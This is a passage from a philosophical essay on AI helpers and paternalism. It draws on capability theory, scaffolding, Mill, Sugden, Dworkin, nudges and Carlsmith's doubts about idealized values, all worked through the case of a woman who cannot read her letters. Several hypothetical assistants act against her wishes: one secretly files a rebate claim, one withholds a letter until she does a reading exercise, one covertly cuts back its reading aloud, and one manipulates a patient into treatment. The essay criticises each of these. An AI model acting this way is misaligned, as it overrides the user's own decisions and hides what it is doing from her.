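A smaller set, Q∗, contains only the bundles that also give her a minimum of every basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example. A bundle b belongs to Q∗ if the amount it provides, r(b), is at least the minimum, θ, for every capability.

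The model also represents what she values, using a function v that scores each bundle on each of her goals. The scores need not add up to one number. Suppose she cares about quiet and money and scores each out of five. If she ignores officials, she gets 5 for quiet and 2 for money. If she pursues every benefit, she gets 3 for quiet and 4 for money. If she quarrels with officials and wins nothing, she gets 3 for quiet and 2 for money. Quarrelling is a poor choice because each of the other lives is equal on one goal and better on the other. Those two lives are maximal in Sen's sense, and her values do not rank one above the other.

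London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for permissible help. First, it must leave the person at least one way of living above all the minimums, so Q∗ must not be empty. Second, for every maximal life she had before, she must still have one that is at least as good on every one of her goals. An assistant may therefore remove the option of quarrelling. It may not make the quiet life impossible, even if it raises the money in the other life from 4 to 5, because the other life scores only 3 for quiet and the quiet life scores 5.

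Permissible help may still benefit her very little. A speaker that plays music without her picking up her phone adds something to Q, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. Help is meaningful if it improves her basic capabilities or her maximal lives. If the assistant reads her the housing office's offer and files the claim with her agreement, she might get 5 for quiet and 4 for money, which is better than both of the lives open to her before.

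As written, though, London and Heidari's formula for improving basic capabilities has a gap. It compares the bundles in Q∗ before and after the help. Someone who falls below even one minimum has nothing in Q∗ beforehand, so lifting her above it would not count, although they describe this as the most significant kind of benefit. They could fix this by counting any change from an empty Q∗ to a non-empty one. The gap matters here because a woman who can't read may well be below the minimum.

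### When a correct prediction is not enough

The model also covers paternalism. London and Heidari borrow a case in which two friends are chatting on a subway platform when one, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train. The other drags him off before the doors close. London and Heidari hold that this is justified because the rescuer knows what his friend would have chosen with a clear head, the friend is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the burden of a tug on the arm does not outweigh the risk of ending up at the wrong end of the city.

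Paternalism is unjustified if any of the four conditions is missing. This test is strict for an AI whose main strength is prediction, because even a perfect prediction supplies only the knowledge of what she would choose. An assistant that secretly files the claim fails because it had time to read her the letter. An assistant that withholds the clinic's letter until she finishes a reading exercise also fails, because she knows what a reading exercise is and doesn't want one today, and missing an appointment could harm her more than missing a lesson.

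The goals in v are those the woman would endorse when well informed and thinking carefully, and London and Heidari distinguish them from passing desires. So the model includes an idealized preference, but it has a smaller role than in Railton's or Yudkowsky's theories. The helper uses v to work out which lives it must leave open to her, and she chooses among them.

### Reading aloud, lessons and what the model leaves out

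In the model, a phone that reads aloud adds a resource, while a reading class changes the woman herself. The housing office could also change the conditions around her by writing more plainly and putting someone at a counter to answer questions.

| Help | What it changes | Her options today | Her options in six months | If she loses her phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone reads her letters aloud | Resources (x) | She can find out what any letter says | The same | She loses them |
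| She takes reading lessons | Her skills (c) | Nothing new, and fewer free evenings | She can read simple letters herself | She keeps them |
| The housing office writes plainly and staffs a counter | Social conditions (s) | She can understand more letters and ask about the rest | The same | She keeps them |

London and Heidari say that choosing among these kinds of help is always an ethical question. They add that once someone relies on an AI for something essential, its faults become dangerous to that person. If the phone misreads the date of an eviction hearing, a woman who cannot read has no way of noticing.

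But the model describes a single moment. When she chooses, she can decide which resources to use but not what her skills are, so London and Heidari treat c as fixed. They note that skills grow, as when adult learners practise putting letters together until repetition turns the activity into an ability. Their model leaves out how actions and abilities interact over a whole life, and it also holds v fixed.

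Judged on the first evening, then, the lessons do no good at all, and the phone wins easily. To compare them fairly, the model needs a rule for how her skills change:

c next month = g(c, f, x, s this month)

If the phone reads her everything, c will probably be about the same next month. If she tries the words she nearly knows and the phone reads the rest, c will be slightly higher, so next month's Q will be larger. The assistant would then be choosing among sequences of months. Lessons are not necessarily the better choice, though. If the phone is reliable, she may deal with just as many letters either way, and the case for lessons then rests on what the phone can't give her, such as privacy or being able to help her son with his homework.

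Growth also affects the minimums. London and Heidari let θ depend on c to allow for people whose disabilities put some capabilities out of reach. But c also includes skills a person has never learned. Unless someone separates the two, the same rule could lower the minimum for anyone who missed school. The minimum should depend on what a person could learn with decent help, not on what she can do now.

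Changing values are harder to account for. If she starts lessons wanting quiet and finishes them wanting to organise the tenants, the same help may be good by one set of values and bad by the other. A cautious rule would require help to pass the second condition under both. The lessons would pass if she could still live quietly afterwards, and fail if learning had made that life impossible. Other cases would fall in between, such as when she could go back to her old life but would no longer be content with it.

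The model also leaves out Sen's comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result came about. London and Heidari assess only the options a person has before she chooses, so they rate two kinds of help equally if both leave her with the same options, even if she worked for those options in one case and was given them in the other.

### Help that is meant to end

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, described two children who both score as eight-year-olds when tested alone. With some help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other can solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. He thought teaching should aim at this zone because what a child can do with help today, she will be able to do alone tomorrow.

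Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term "scaffolding", which Vygotsky did not use, in their 1976 article *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*. They studied 30 children aged three to five who were building a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. The three-year-olds often ignored what the tutor said, so she mostly showed them the blocks and coaxed them. Talking worked better with the four-year-olds, and the five-year-olds mainly wanted her to check their work or help them past a difficulty.

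The tutor's work included catching the child's interest, simplifying the task, keeping the child on it, pointing out mistakes, easing frustration and demonstrating. Wood, Bruner and Ross warned that easing frustration could make a child too dependent on the tutor, which is one reason the help has to fade. An assistant for the letters would have to let the woman try some words and get them wrong to find out when it could help less. A product designed to please its users may not do that.

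Wood, Bruner and Ross also found that children could recognise a correct construction before they could build one. They concluded that a learner must be able to recognise a solution before she can benefit from help in reaching it. Reading fits this condition well, because the woman knows what it would be like to get through a letter from the clinic, and both she and the assistant can tell whether she has managed it.

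Scaffolding suits values much less well. The tutor knew what the finished pyramid looked like, but nobody knows what the woman should end up wanting. An assistant can scaffold some of the skills she needs to think about her life, such as comparing offers or noticing that a letter is written to frighten her. But if it starts treating some of her conclusions as successes and others as mistakes, it is again serving an outcome it chose.

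### Aid that overrides and aid that undercuts

David Ellerman, who spent ten years at the World Bank, found the same difficulty in foreign aid. Aid agencies say they help people to help themselves. In *Helping People Help Themselves*, Ellerman (2004) argues that this is a puzzle, because the helper wants people to act for their own reasons, but any reward or pressure the helper applies gives them a reason from outside.

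Ellerman thinks most help goes wrong in one of two ways, the first of which is overriding people. World Bank loans, for example, came with conditions, sometimes more than a hundred, and the Bank paid many loans in instalments as governments complied. Ellerman argues that a government which reforms for the money will carry out the reform badly and drop it when it can. Opponents of the reform can also now argue that it is a surrender to foreigners.

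Other help undercuts people by giving them a reason to stay in need, as when aid continues only for as long as they need it. Ellerman exempts short-term disaster relief, but he notes that even the Marshall Plan, which he considers a success, raised some worry of this kind. Robert Marjolin, its French architect, wrote in 1952 that European governments were becoming less willing to put their own finances in order because they thought they could always call on American money.

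Ellerman therefore tells helpers not to override or undercut people's capacity to help themselves. Helpers should start from where people are, see the world through their eyes and respect their autonomy. He would rather train local people who do a job badly at first than bring in foreigners who do it well but leave nobody behind who can. He suggests asking people to contribute their own money, as evidence that they wanted the project before anyone offered to pay for it. He would also put them in touch with others who have solved the same problem.

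Ellerman applies the same rules to knowledge. An adviser can override people's judgment by using one-sided arguments and selected statistics to lead them to the right conclusion, or undercut it by giving them conclusions so they don't have to think. He prefers what the mathematician George Polya called inside help, a question that the student could have asked herself. Instead of giving the woman outside help by telling her "You have until the 14th", an adviser could ask "Where do these letters usually put the date?", and she may ask herself the same question next time.

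This kind of help looks worse at first. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025) retells Ashby's example of a father who has ten minutes to teach his child some English words. He can explain a few words or show the child how to use a dictionary. After ten minutes with the dictionary, the child hasn't learned any words, but what the child can learn no longer depends on how much time the father has.

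Ellerman supports this case mainly by showing that eight thinkers from fields such as teaching, management and psychotherapy came to similar conclusions, which is weak evidence because he chose thinkers who agreed. He also blames the methods of aid agencies for the disappointing record of development aid, which could have other causes. And he goes too far in suggesting that outside motives can't lead to lasting change. A government may adopt a reform to get a loan and keep the reform because it works, and many people who love reading learned to read because an adult made them. Ellerman himself accepts that humanity could conquer smallpox as an engineering task.

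His point about the interests of helpers seems much stronger. He observes that people who help others for a living are supposed to make their own jobs unnecessary, but organisations that need the income tend to find more needs to meet. He says that helpers should count a relationship as successful only if it ends, just as a school should graduate its pupils. A company that charges a monthly fee for a reading assistant, for example, loses income when a customer learns to read.

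### Scaffolds and crutches in AI

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, applies these ideas to AI under the name "scaffolded autonomy". It models this on the relationship with a good lawyer or doctor. A client goes to a lawyer for better judgment than her own, not just to have her instructions carried out, but she still makes the final decision.

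The paper proposes judging an assistant partly by "scaffolded success", which means that the user completes the task while building the skill to do it alone later or to supervise it as an expert would. Allowing supervision makes this much looser than Vygotsky's or Wood's idea of teaching, because the user could always need the assistant. That may be sensible for tax returns, but it makes little sense for reading, since someone who can't read a letter can't check whether a phone has read it aloud correctly.

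According to *Positive Alignment*, most existing tests of whether AI supports human flourishing consist of single questions and answers. The paper calls for studies that follow users over time to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Trials of AI tutors have begun to address this question. Because such studies are slow, the paper also suggests looking for short-term signs, such as whether users feel more competent and independent, or move from impulsive desires to ones they endorse on reflection.

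Those signs would be easy to corrupt. An assistant trained to produce reflective desires might learn to coach people into sounding reflective. A user may also feel more competent because the assistant has praised her. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes the general problem that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan proposes measuring a system's value by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. Testing whether the woman can read an unfamiliar letter with the phone switched off would be harder to game than asking how she feels.

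*Positive Alignment* also calls for assistants that can sometimes resist a user's short-term preferences when these conflict with her stated long-term goals. Suppose the woman says in January that she wants to learn to read, and in March tells the assistant just to read her the letter. The paper considers such help legitimate if she authorised it, and an imposition if someone else set the goal. But she authorised it in January and seems to be withdrawing her permission in March.

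London and Heidari's example of a person who installs software to block late-night messages before going out drinking is a better guide. The person asked for the restriction, anticipated the exact situation, and limited how long the restriction would last and what it would cover. The woman could similarly ask the assistant to spend two months making her try to read each letter before it reads it to her, with an exception for anything from the clinic. If she had only said that she would like to read one day, that would be far too vague to justify refusing to read her a letter in March.

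### Who chooses the capabilities?

Anyone who sets out to build people's capabilities has to choose which ones. The woman could have spent her evenings sewing, praying or sleeping instead of reading, but somebody decided that reading mattered more. A critic can reasonably say that choosing which abilities to build imposes a view of the good life just as surely as acting on a predicted end-state does.

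London and Heidari reply that their minimums do not rest on any particular view of the good life. People disagree about how to live, but they share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life, and they need the basic capabilities to do so. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the list merely reflects professors' tastes, but it is not completely neutral. A member of a strict religious community may think that the best life is one that nobody would consider revising. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that some cultures openly reject values such as free thinking and individual agency.

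Nussbaum answers that governments should secure capabilities and leave adults free not to use them. The religious man can learn to read and then read only scripture, just as someone who fasts can have food and not eat it. This removes much of the objection for adults but less of it for children, whom Nussbaum would require to go to school. An unwanted option can also change a life, since someone who could leave her village but stays may have to explain to herself and her relatives why.

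Sen would let people settle the list by public discussion. *Positive Alignment* similarly proposes that many communities and organisations offer their own versions of an AI assistant's values, so that users can choose among them and no single company decides for everyone. One of its examples is a parent who buys a homeschooling package from an educational charity, but the person changed by that package is the child, who didn't choose it. Even an adult who chooses for herself must rely on the knowledge and values she has before the assistant's help has any effect.

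Ruan accepts that such choices are unavoidable and asks designers to state them before measuring anything: who should benefit, on which dimensions, over what period, compared with what, and who has the authority to decide. Stating a choice lets the people affected dispute it, though it doesn't justify the choice.

The critic also needs to say what the alternative would be. An assistant that reads the woman's letters to her for ten years shapes her abilities too, by leaving them where they were, so the fact that lessons would influence her abilities can't be a decisive objection to them. The objection is strongest when teaching an ability also teaches a value, as in a course that teaches people to question their elders. It is much weaker against reading and arithmetic, which people with completely opposed aims all find useful.

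The capability approach therefore gives the assistant a good reason to offer the woman lessons, and perhaps to offer them again when her son brings home his first book. If she understands the offer and would rather have her evenings free, Sen, Nussbaum, and London and Heidari would all say the assistant shouldn't insist.

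## The case for serving what people want now, and the dispute over paternalism

An assistant that offers the woman lessons again after she has turned them down assumes that she may have misjudged how to spend her evenings, and one that files the rebate claim behind her back assumes that she has misjudged the housing office. Some philosophers and economists distrust both delivering a result and guiding someone towards one, because either way the helper claims to know the person's interests better than she does. They think helpers usually don't know better, or have no right to act on that knowledge even when they do.

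### Mill on knowledge and practice

John Stuart Mill gave an argument of each kind in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and has far more at stake. Officials have to work from general beliefs about people, which may be false or, even when true, may not fit the person in front of them. Mill also argued that others may advise a person, even when she hasn't asked, but she has the final say.

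Mill's other argument would hold even if officials knew best. He thought that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they choose, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone might stay on a good path without using them, but Mill asks what such a person would be worth. In *On Liberty*, he imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the stunted men and women of his day with these machines.

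A capable AI weakens only the argument from knowledge, which loses force as predictions improve. Mill's official had never met the woman, but an assistant that has read her letters for three years may predict better than her sister which ones will frighten her. The argument from practice keeps its force, but it is an awkward reason for simply doing what she asks, because a woman who tells her phone to deal with everything gets hardly any practice in choosing. Mill thought people should often do a job themselves even when officials would do it better, because the work educates them. Here he sounds like a defender of the path, but unlike the more insistent tutors, he would use only persuasion on anyone past the age of schooling.

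He also made an exception that fits her case closely. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1972) quotes Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* on things that improve a person's character, where Mill says that uneducated people cannot judge the value of education and that those who most need it usually want it least. Mill was discussing services that a government might offer without forcing anyone to use them, so the passage supports offering a free evening class but not making it compulsory.

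Mill was warier of advisers who profit from their advice. His example in *On Liberty* was the keeper of a gambling house, but the same worry applies to a company that would lose a subscriber if the woman learned to read.

### Opportunity instead of corrected preferences

The economist Robert Sugden reaches a similar position without assuming that people know best. Behavioural economists have found that people's choices change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which dish comes first on a cafeteria counter. Many of them conclude that errors hide people's true preferences, and that policy should satisfy those preferences. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, describes this view as assuming an inner rational agent trapped in an error-prone psychological shell. He and his colleagues see no good evidence that the inner agent exists. If a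 well-informed and attentive diner would still take whichever dish came first, then removing her errors would not reveal which dish she really prefers. An AI that tried to calculate people's idealized preferences would often fail because those preferences don't exist.

Sugden imagines a cafeteria customer, Jane, who is seriously overweight, knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cream cake. She might explain that she always resolves to take the fruit but can't resist the cake. Or she might say that she enjoys cake and doesn't want to live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that experts keep changing their minds. A psychologist could find a bias behind almost any of these answers, but Jane admits to a mistake only in the first. Anyone who corrects her choice in the other cases is acting on their own judgment of what is good for her.

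Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, therefore proposes that economists ask what people have the opportunity to do instead of what they truly prefer. He counts more opportunity as better for each person, including the opportunity to change her mind. People can accept this rule without believing their preferences are consistent. Sugden also thinks economists address their advice to the wrong person. Someone who believes a choice would be bad for the woman should tell her, not a self-appointed guardian. If the assistant has a good argument for claiming the rebate, it should make that argument to her.

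*Taking psychology seriously*, a reply from researchers who study motivation, calls the proposal a step in the right direction that still takes too little from psychology. Sugden maintains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that opportunity comes before welfare and its ingredients, such as health or a sense of agency. But lessons would reduce the woman's opportunities this winter and give her others next year, and his rule that "more is better" doesn't settle whether that exchange is worthwhile. Sugden would leave that to her, which is consistent, but his theory doesn't help her decide.

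### Feinberg's soft and hard paternalism

Few people reject all interference. Mill describes a man starting across a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize him because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man is an adult in a normal state of mind, the official may warn him but must then let him cross.

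The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general position, soft paternalism, on this distinction. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man at the bridge who speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist may hold him until someone learns whether he knows about the danger, while a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even if he does. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson (2005) traces Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism to a doctrine of personal sovereignty, on which an adult rules her own life much as a country rules its territory.

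The woman's order to discard everything from the housing office rests on a false belief about what is in the envelope. A soft paternalist would let the assistant keep the letter long enough to tell her about the rebate, but would require it to discard the letter if she still wanted that.

How much soft paternalism permits depends on how well informed and calm someone must be before her choice counts as voluntary. If the assistant wouldn't accept her refusal until she understood housing law, soft paternalism would permit nearly everything hard paternalism does. An AI that knows a great deal could always find another fact she hasn't considered. The standard should therefore rise with the danger, as it does for a surgeon's patient, and it should be low when she risks only missing a rebate.

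### Consent before and afterwards

Dworkin allows more interference than Feinberg does, and seeks to justify it by consent. The clearest case is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later demands to be released, because he knows what the Sirens' song does to men. When he begs them to untie him, they may refuse, because this is the change of mind he wanted them to guard against.

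Parents can't get consent of this kind from a small child. Dworkin describes their restrictions as a wager that the child will one day recognise the wisdom of them. He calls this future-oriented consent, and he means it to limit parents to restrictions the child will come to welcome. Some philosophers extended the idea to adults, arguing that officials who coerce an irrational person are carrying out her real will and so are not interfering with her freedom. Dworkin rejects this. An official who locks someone in for her own good is still restricting her freedom, and should have to justify it. The same is true of an AI that acts because it predicts the woman will thank it later.

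For adults, Dworkin proposes something like an insurance policy. Rational people know that they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, so they might agree in advance to some protection against their own worst decisions. He thinks they would accept it most readily for dangerous choices that are hard to reverse. He thinks they would also accept a waiting period for decisions made in despair, such as suicide, but not an absolute ban.

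Dworkin tests the idea on smokers. One smoker doesn't know the risks and needs only information. Another knows them and wants to stop but can't, so coercion would help him do what he already wants. A third knows the figures but discounts them because the illness is decades away. Anyone who would coerce him has to show that weighing the risks accurately would lead him to stop, which involves a judgment about values. Dworkin also describes a driver who insists that the trouble of fastening a seat belt outweighs the risk of injury. After a bad crash, the driver would probably admit that the belt was not much trouble. But that is a prediction about how he will later weigh things, whereas a warning that he could break his neck is a prediction about what will happen to him. Dworkin notes that people are much less willing to accept interference based on a prediction about values.

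As safeguards, Dworkin requires the authorities to prove the harm and to use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive. He also admits that a dispute over what rational people would agree to can easily be a disguised dispute over values. This difficulty is just as serious for anyone extrapolating human values.

### Nudges and what people thank you for

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein looked for a way to help people without forcing them. They define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing options or much changing the financial incentives. For example, an employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let anyone opt out. The aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

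Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says that making people better off by their own judgment usually means helping them do what they already intend. For example, Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. Other people need help with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and finally quits because he can't bear the pictures of diseased lungs on the packets.

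Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people are like Ted. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 percent said yes. Sugden objects that the question covers every part of life, and that it began by telling people how many others have the problem, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. However, the gamblers who most need the button may be the least likely to press it.

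Sunstein's test is harder to apply when people would approve of whichever option they were nudged toward. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. If her employer had enrolled her in the expensive plan, she would have liked that one instead. Thomas is unsure about a risky operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that their approval cannot decide which way to nudge them. He would look directly at their welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He still thinks approval is useful because it rules out nudges people come to resent.

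Sugden's reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), casts doubt even on Thomas's contentment. On his way to the operating theatre, Thomas might see a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. He approved of the operation as his doctor had described it, so his approval can't show that the description was the right one.

Approval afterwards is evidence that a change helped someone only if people are more likely to approve of changes that help them than of changes that harm them. Suppose 95 percent of people approve of a change that made them better off, and 90 percent approve of one that made them worse off, because they have got used to it. If the chance that the change helped was initially 50 percent, approval raises it only to about 51 percent, while a complaint lowers it to about 33 percent. When an intervention tends to make people approve of it, a helper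 can therefore learn much more from a complaint than from approval.

The same problem affects the woman's lessons. A tenants' hall and a church might leave her with different aims, and she would thank the teacher in either case. It also affects Dworkin's wager, since strict religious parents and secular parents can both raise children who are grateful for their upbringing. Thanks are better evidence when they match something the person wanted beforehand. When Thaler took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were eating too fast, they thanked him immediately. On the most natural reading, they had wanted to stop even while eating. Approval is also better evidence if the person still approves after hearing the case against the change, or has lived both ways and could still go back.

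### Conly's defence of coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges don't go far enough. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she accepts that people often choose badly by their own standards, and concludes that the state should sometimes take the choice away. For example, she argues that governments should ban cigarettes instead of printing warnings on them, because most smokers want long and healthy lives. She thinks people overrate the value of leaving one another to choose, given how badly they reason about how to achieve their own goals. She would allow a ban only if it serves goals that people really have, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

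Conly's position has an advantage over hidden steering, because everyone can see a ban and voters can repeal it. But a ban also applies to the smoker who has thought about it and would rather smoke. Feinberg, writing about laws against immorality in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, also objects that people who are forced to behave well can hardly develop critical judgment. An AI could in theory assess people one at a time and exempt the contented smoker, but that would replace a public law with private verdicts that nobody had debated and voters could not overturn.

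Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, sees this danger in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's preferences about their whole future lives and help satisfy them. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment she knows would be good for her because she fears the pain. A preference-satisfying AI might decide that she really wants the treatment, and push or manipulate her into it. Wright, who follows Kant, wants an AI that first respects her refusal and then helps with her fear. Both AIs would try to calm her, and they would act differently only if she stayed afraid. Russell's machines are meant to remain uncertain about what people want and so to ask before acting, which reduces the danger. But the patient's protection then depends on that uncertainty, which may be small in a machine that predicts people well.

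### Preferences shaped by hardship

Serving present wants looks much less respectful when hardship has shaped them. Jon Elster, a social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster sees nothing wrong with a person training herself to want less, but the fox doesn't notice his taste changing.

Sen's best-known evidence is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men could move up to the better-paid work of moulding bricks. Jayamma regarded this as the way things were and didn't complain.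 An assistant that served only her present wants might find her a better pad for her head without mentioning the better-paid work.

Nussbaum also met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity. A sceptic could say the programme produced these demands, just as the employer's default produced Mary's liking for her health plan. But dirty water makes people ill whether or not they mind it, so some evidence that the demands were reasonable doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Such evidence is harder to find for a new interest in politics or religion.

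Mill recognised this problem when he wrote of people so used to custom that "the mind itself is bowed to the yoke" and they no longer have any wishes except customary ones. He hoped they would learn from neighbours who lived differently, and he didn't want officials to choose for them. Sugden's approach also handles the problem better than one might expect. Since he measures opportunities without looking at preferences, he can say that Jayamma lacks the opportunity to mould bricks, whether or not she wants it. A critic can then object to her situation without claiming that her mind is defective. It is harder to object when a woman has the opportunity and turns it down.

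Serene Khader takes up such cases in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they could not make their own decisions. A mother who eats last and least may have thought carefully about her household's shortage of food. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if her conditions improved and she thought the matter over. Khader says that an outsider who suspects someone has such a preference has a reason to deliberate with her, but that the suspicion alone doesn't entitle the outsider to override her.

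Suppose the assistant asks the woman why she thinks reading is no use to her at her age. She may say that she would be ashamed to sit in a class with her neighbours, which lessons at home would solve, or that her eyes are failing, in which case she needs an optician. Or she may say that she has thought about it and prefers to sew. An assistant that labelled her preference adaptive without asking would treat all three cases alike.

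Khader still relies on a forecast of what someone would want in better conditions. But she uses it to start a conversation in which the person can show that it is wrong, and that seems the right use for it. She also needs some idea of flourishing, which she wants people from different cultures to work out together and keep fairly vague. The conversation can be unequal, because an aid worker often controls the money and a poor woman may agree with him to keep the project going. An AI never gets tired and may have an answer to everything, so the woman must be able to end the discussion without losing its help with her letters.

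### Is teaching less paternalistic than delivering?

Supporting how people come to want something can be gentler than handing them the result, as its supporters often assume, but only if they have agreed to it. An assistant that secretly reads fewer words aloud to the woman each month to make her learn is paternalistic, however much she gains. Consenting to lessons is also harder than consenting to a rebate, because she knows what the money is but not how the lessons may change her. She should therefore be able to reconsider as she goes along.

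Results are often easier to reverse than learning. She can withdraw the claim or send the money back, but she can't unlearn how to read. Some results are permanent too, such as an operation or the loss of a flat. But a course that changes her values may also change whether she would want to go back. So Dworkin's caution about irreversible decisions should also apply to teaching, especially teaching that aims to change what people care about.

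Teachers can also be vaguer about their aims. The organisers of a reading class may hope to produce active citizens but advertise only the reading, whereas an assistant can explain in one sentence that it is claiming a rebate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an office where people paid for their coffee more often after someone hung a picture of a pair of eyes above the machine. Most had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. But in a study of end-of-life care, a default choice worked just as well when patients knew that someone had picked it for its influence. So being open about an influence need not weaken it. If the woman would stop going along with the assistant once she understood what it was doing, the assistant has been bypassing her judgment.

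The two cases also differ in who chooses the direction. With the rebate, she wants the money and the assistant helps her get it, whereas a tutor makes a small choice each week about what she should read or try next. She might happily accept each step and still end up somewhere she would never have agreed to go. A tutor can reduce this risk by asking her to set the goal and by reviewing it with her every few months, with stopping as a real option.

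An assistant that serves only her present wants can't avoid these questions either. It has to read the letters in some order, and she may give less attention to a rebate that comes after four bills than to one that comes before them. It can tell her how it chose the order and change it when she asks.

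## Does what people end up wanting depend on how they get there?

The order in which an assistant reads out four bills and a rebate may change one decision. A person who met the same books, teachers and friends in a different order might also care about different things for the rest of her life. If so, she may have no single set of eventual wants for an AI to serve.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this problem in an essay on the limits of idealized values. He was criticising a view he had more or less held himself, that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He imagines a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. The man moves there with her, starts reading Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else that year, he might now have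 different politics and a different idea of a good life.

### Why learning everything may not help

One might reply that such accidents matter only because life is short. With enough time, Suzy's partner would also read the Stoics' critics, and an idealized version of him would have read every side. This is a good reply for questions of fact, because a person who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability ends up with the same beliefs whichever of two facts she learns first. The woman with the letters will know the same things whether she hears first about the rebate or the deadline.

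The values she ends up with may instead depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much she cares about standing up to her landlord relative to living quietly, and she starts at 0.5. A course at the tenants' hall moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 1, and a course at the church moves her halfway towards 0. If she takes the hall course first, she rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so she ends up preferring to live quietly. If she takes the church course first, she falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she ends up preferring to stand up to her landlord.

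If she kept alternating courses, her view would end up swinging between about one third and two thirds, so her "eventual" view would depend on when somebody asked. The order would stop mattering only if every course counted equally, so that her final view was the average of them all. Real people probably do some averaging and also give recent experiences more weight. Railton's hope of reaching a fully informed self through many small changes depends on averaging.

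Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealized self has to know everything, it presumably has to read the novel. She would call the change brainwashing now but an insight after reading it, and even predicting the change perfectly wouldn't tell her which description is right.

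Even if every route led to the same knowledge, that knowledge might not resolve a person's conflicts. A woman torn between loyalty to her family and a life of her own can learn every fact about both and still be torn. Carlsmith draws on David Hume's view that people can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. Carlsmith reasons that if a few facts aren't enough, all of them together aren't either.

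### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

Carlsmith thinks people picture full information too casually, as if it meant being a bit better read. Having it might require a brain the size of a galaxy, so he imagines a version of himself with one, called "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe describes it as a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling mistake.

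By assumption, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But Joe can't tell whether that process would show him something precious or just replace him with an alien mind that shares his history. In principle, someone could build an equally vast mind starting from a dog, and few owners would want to consult that mind about whether to put the dog down.

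Somebody therefore has to decide which processes count as improvement. One option is to use the person's present views about how she would like to be improved. But she may have no settled view, and asking her to reach one by the best method is like asking a club that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. This option also puts her opinions about methods above everything else she cares about. If her favourite method of reflection led her to conclude that she should stop loving her sister, she might sensibly give up the method. And some people would choose badly, for instance by fixing their beliefs early and never re-examining them.

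The other option is to use the views about improvement that she would hold after being improved, but this is circular, because we need those views to decide what counts as improving her. Requiring that the improved person approve of the process rules out very little, since a brainwashed person could also approve of what was done to her. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to decide how much checking is enough. If ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, we would still need a reason not to use a hundred copies or a billion years.

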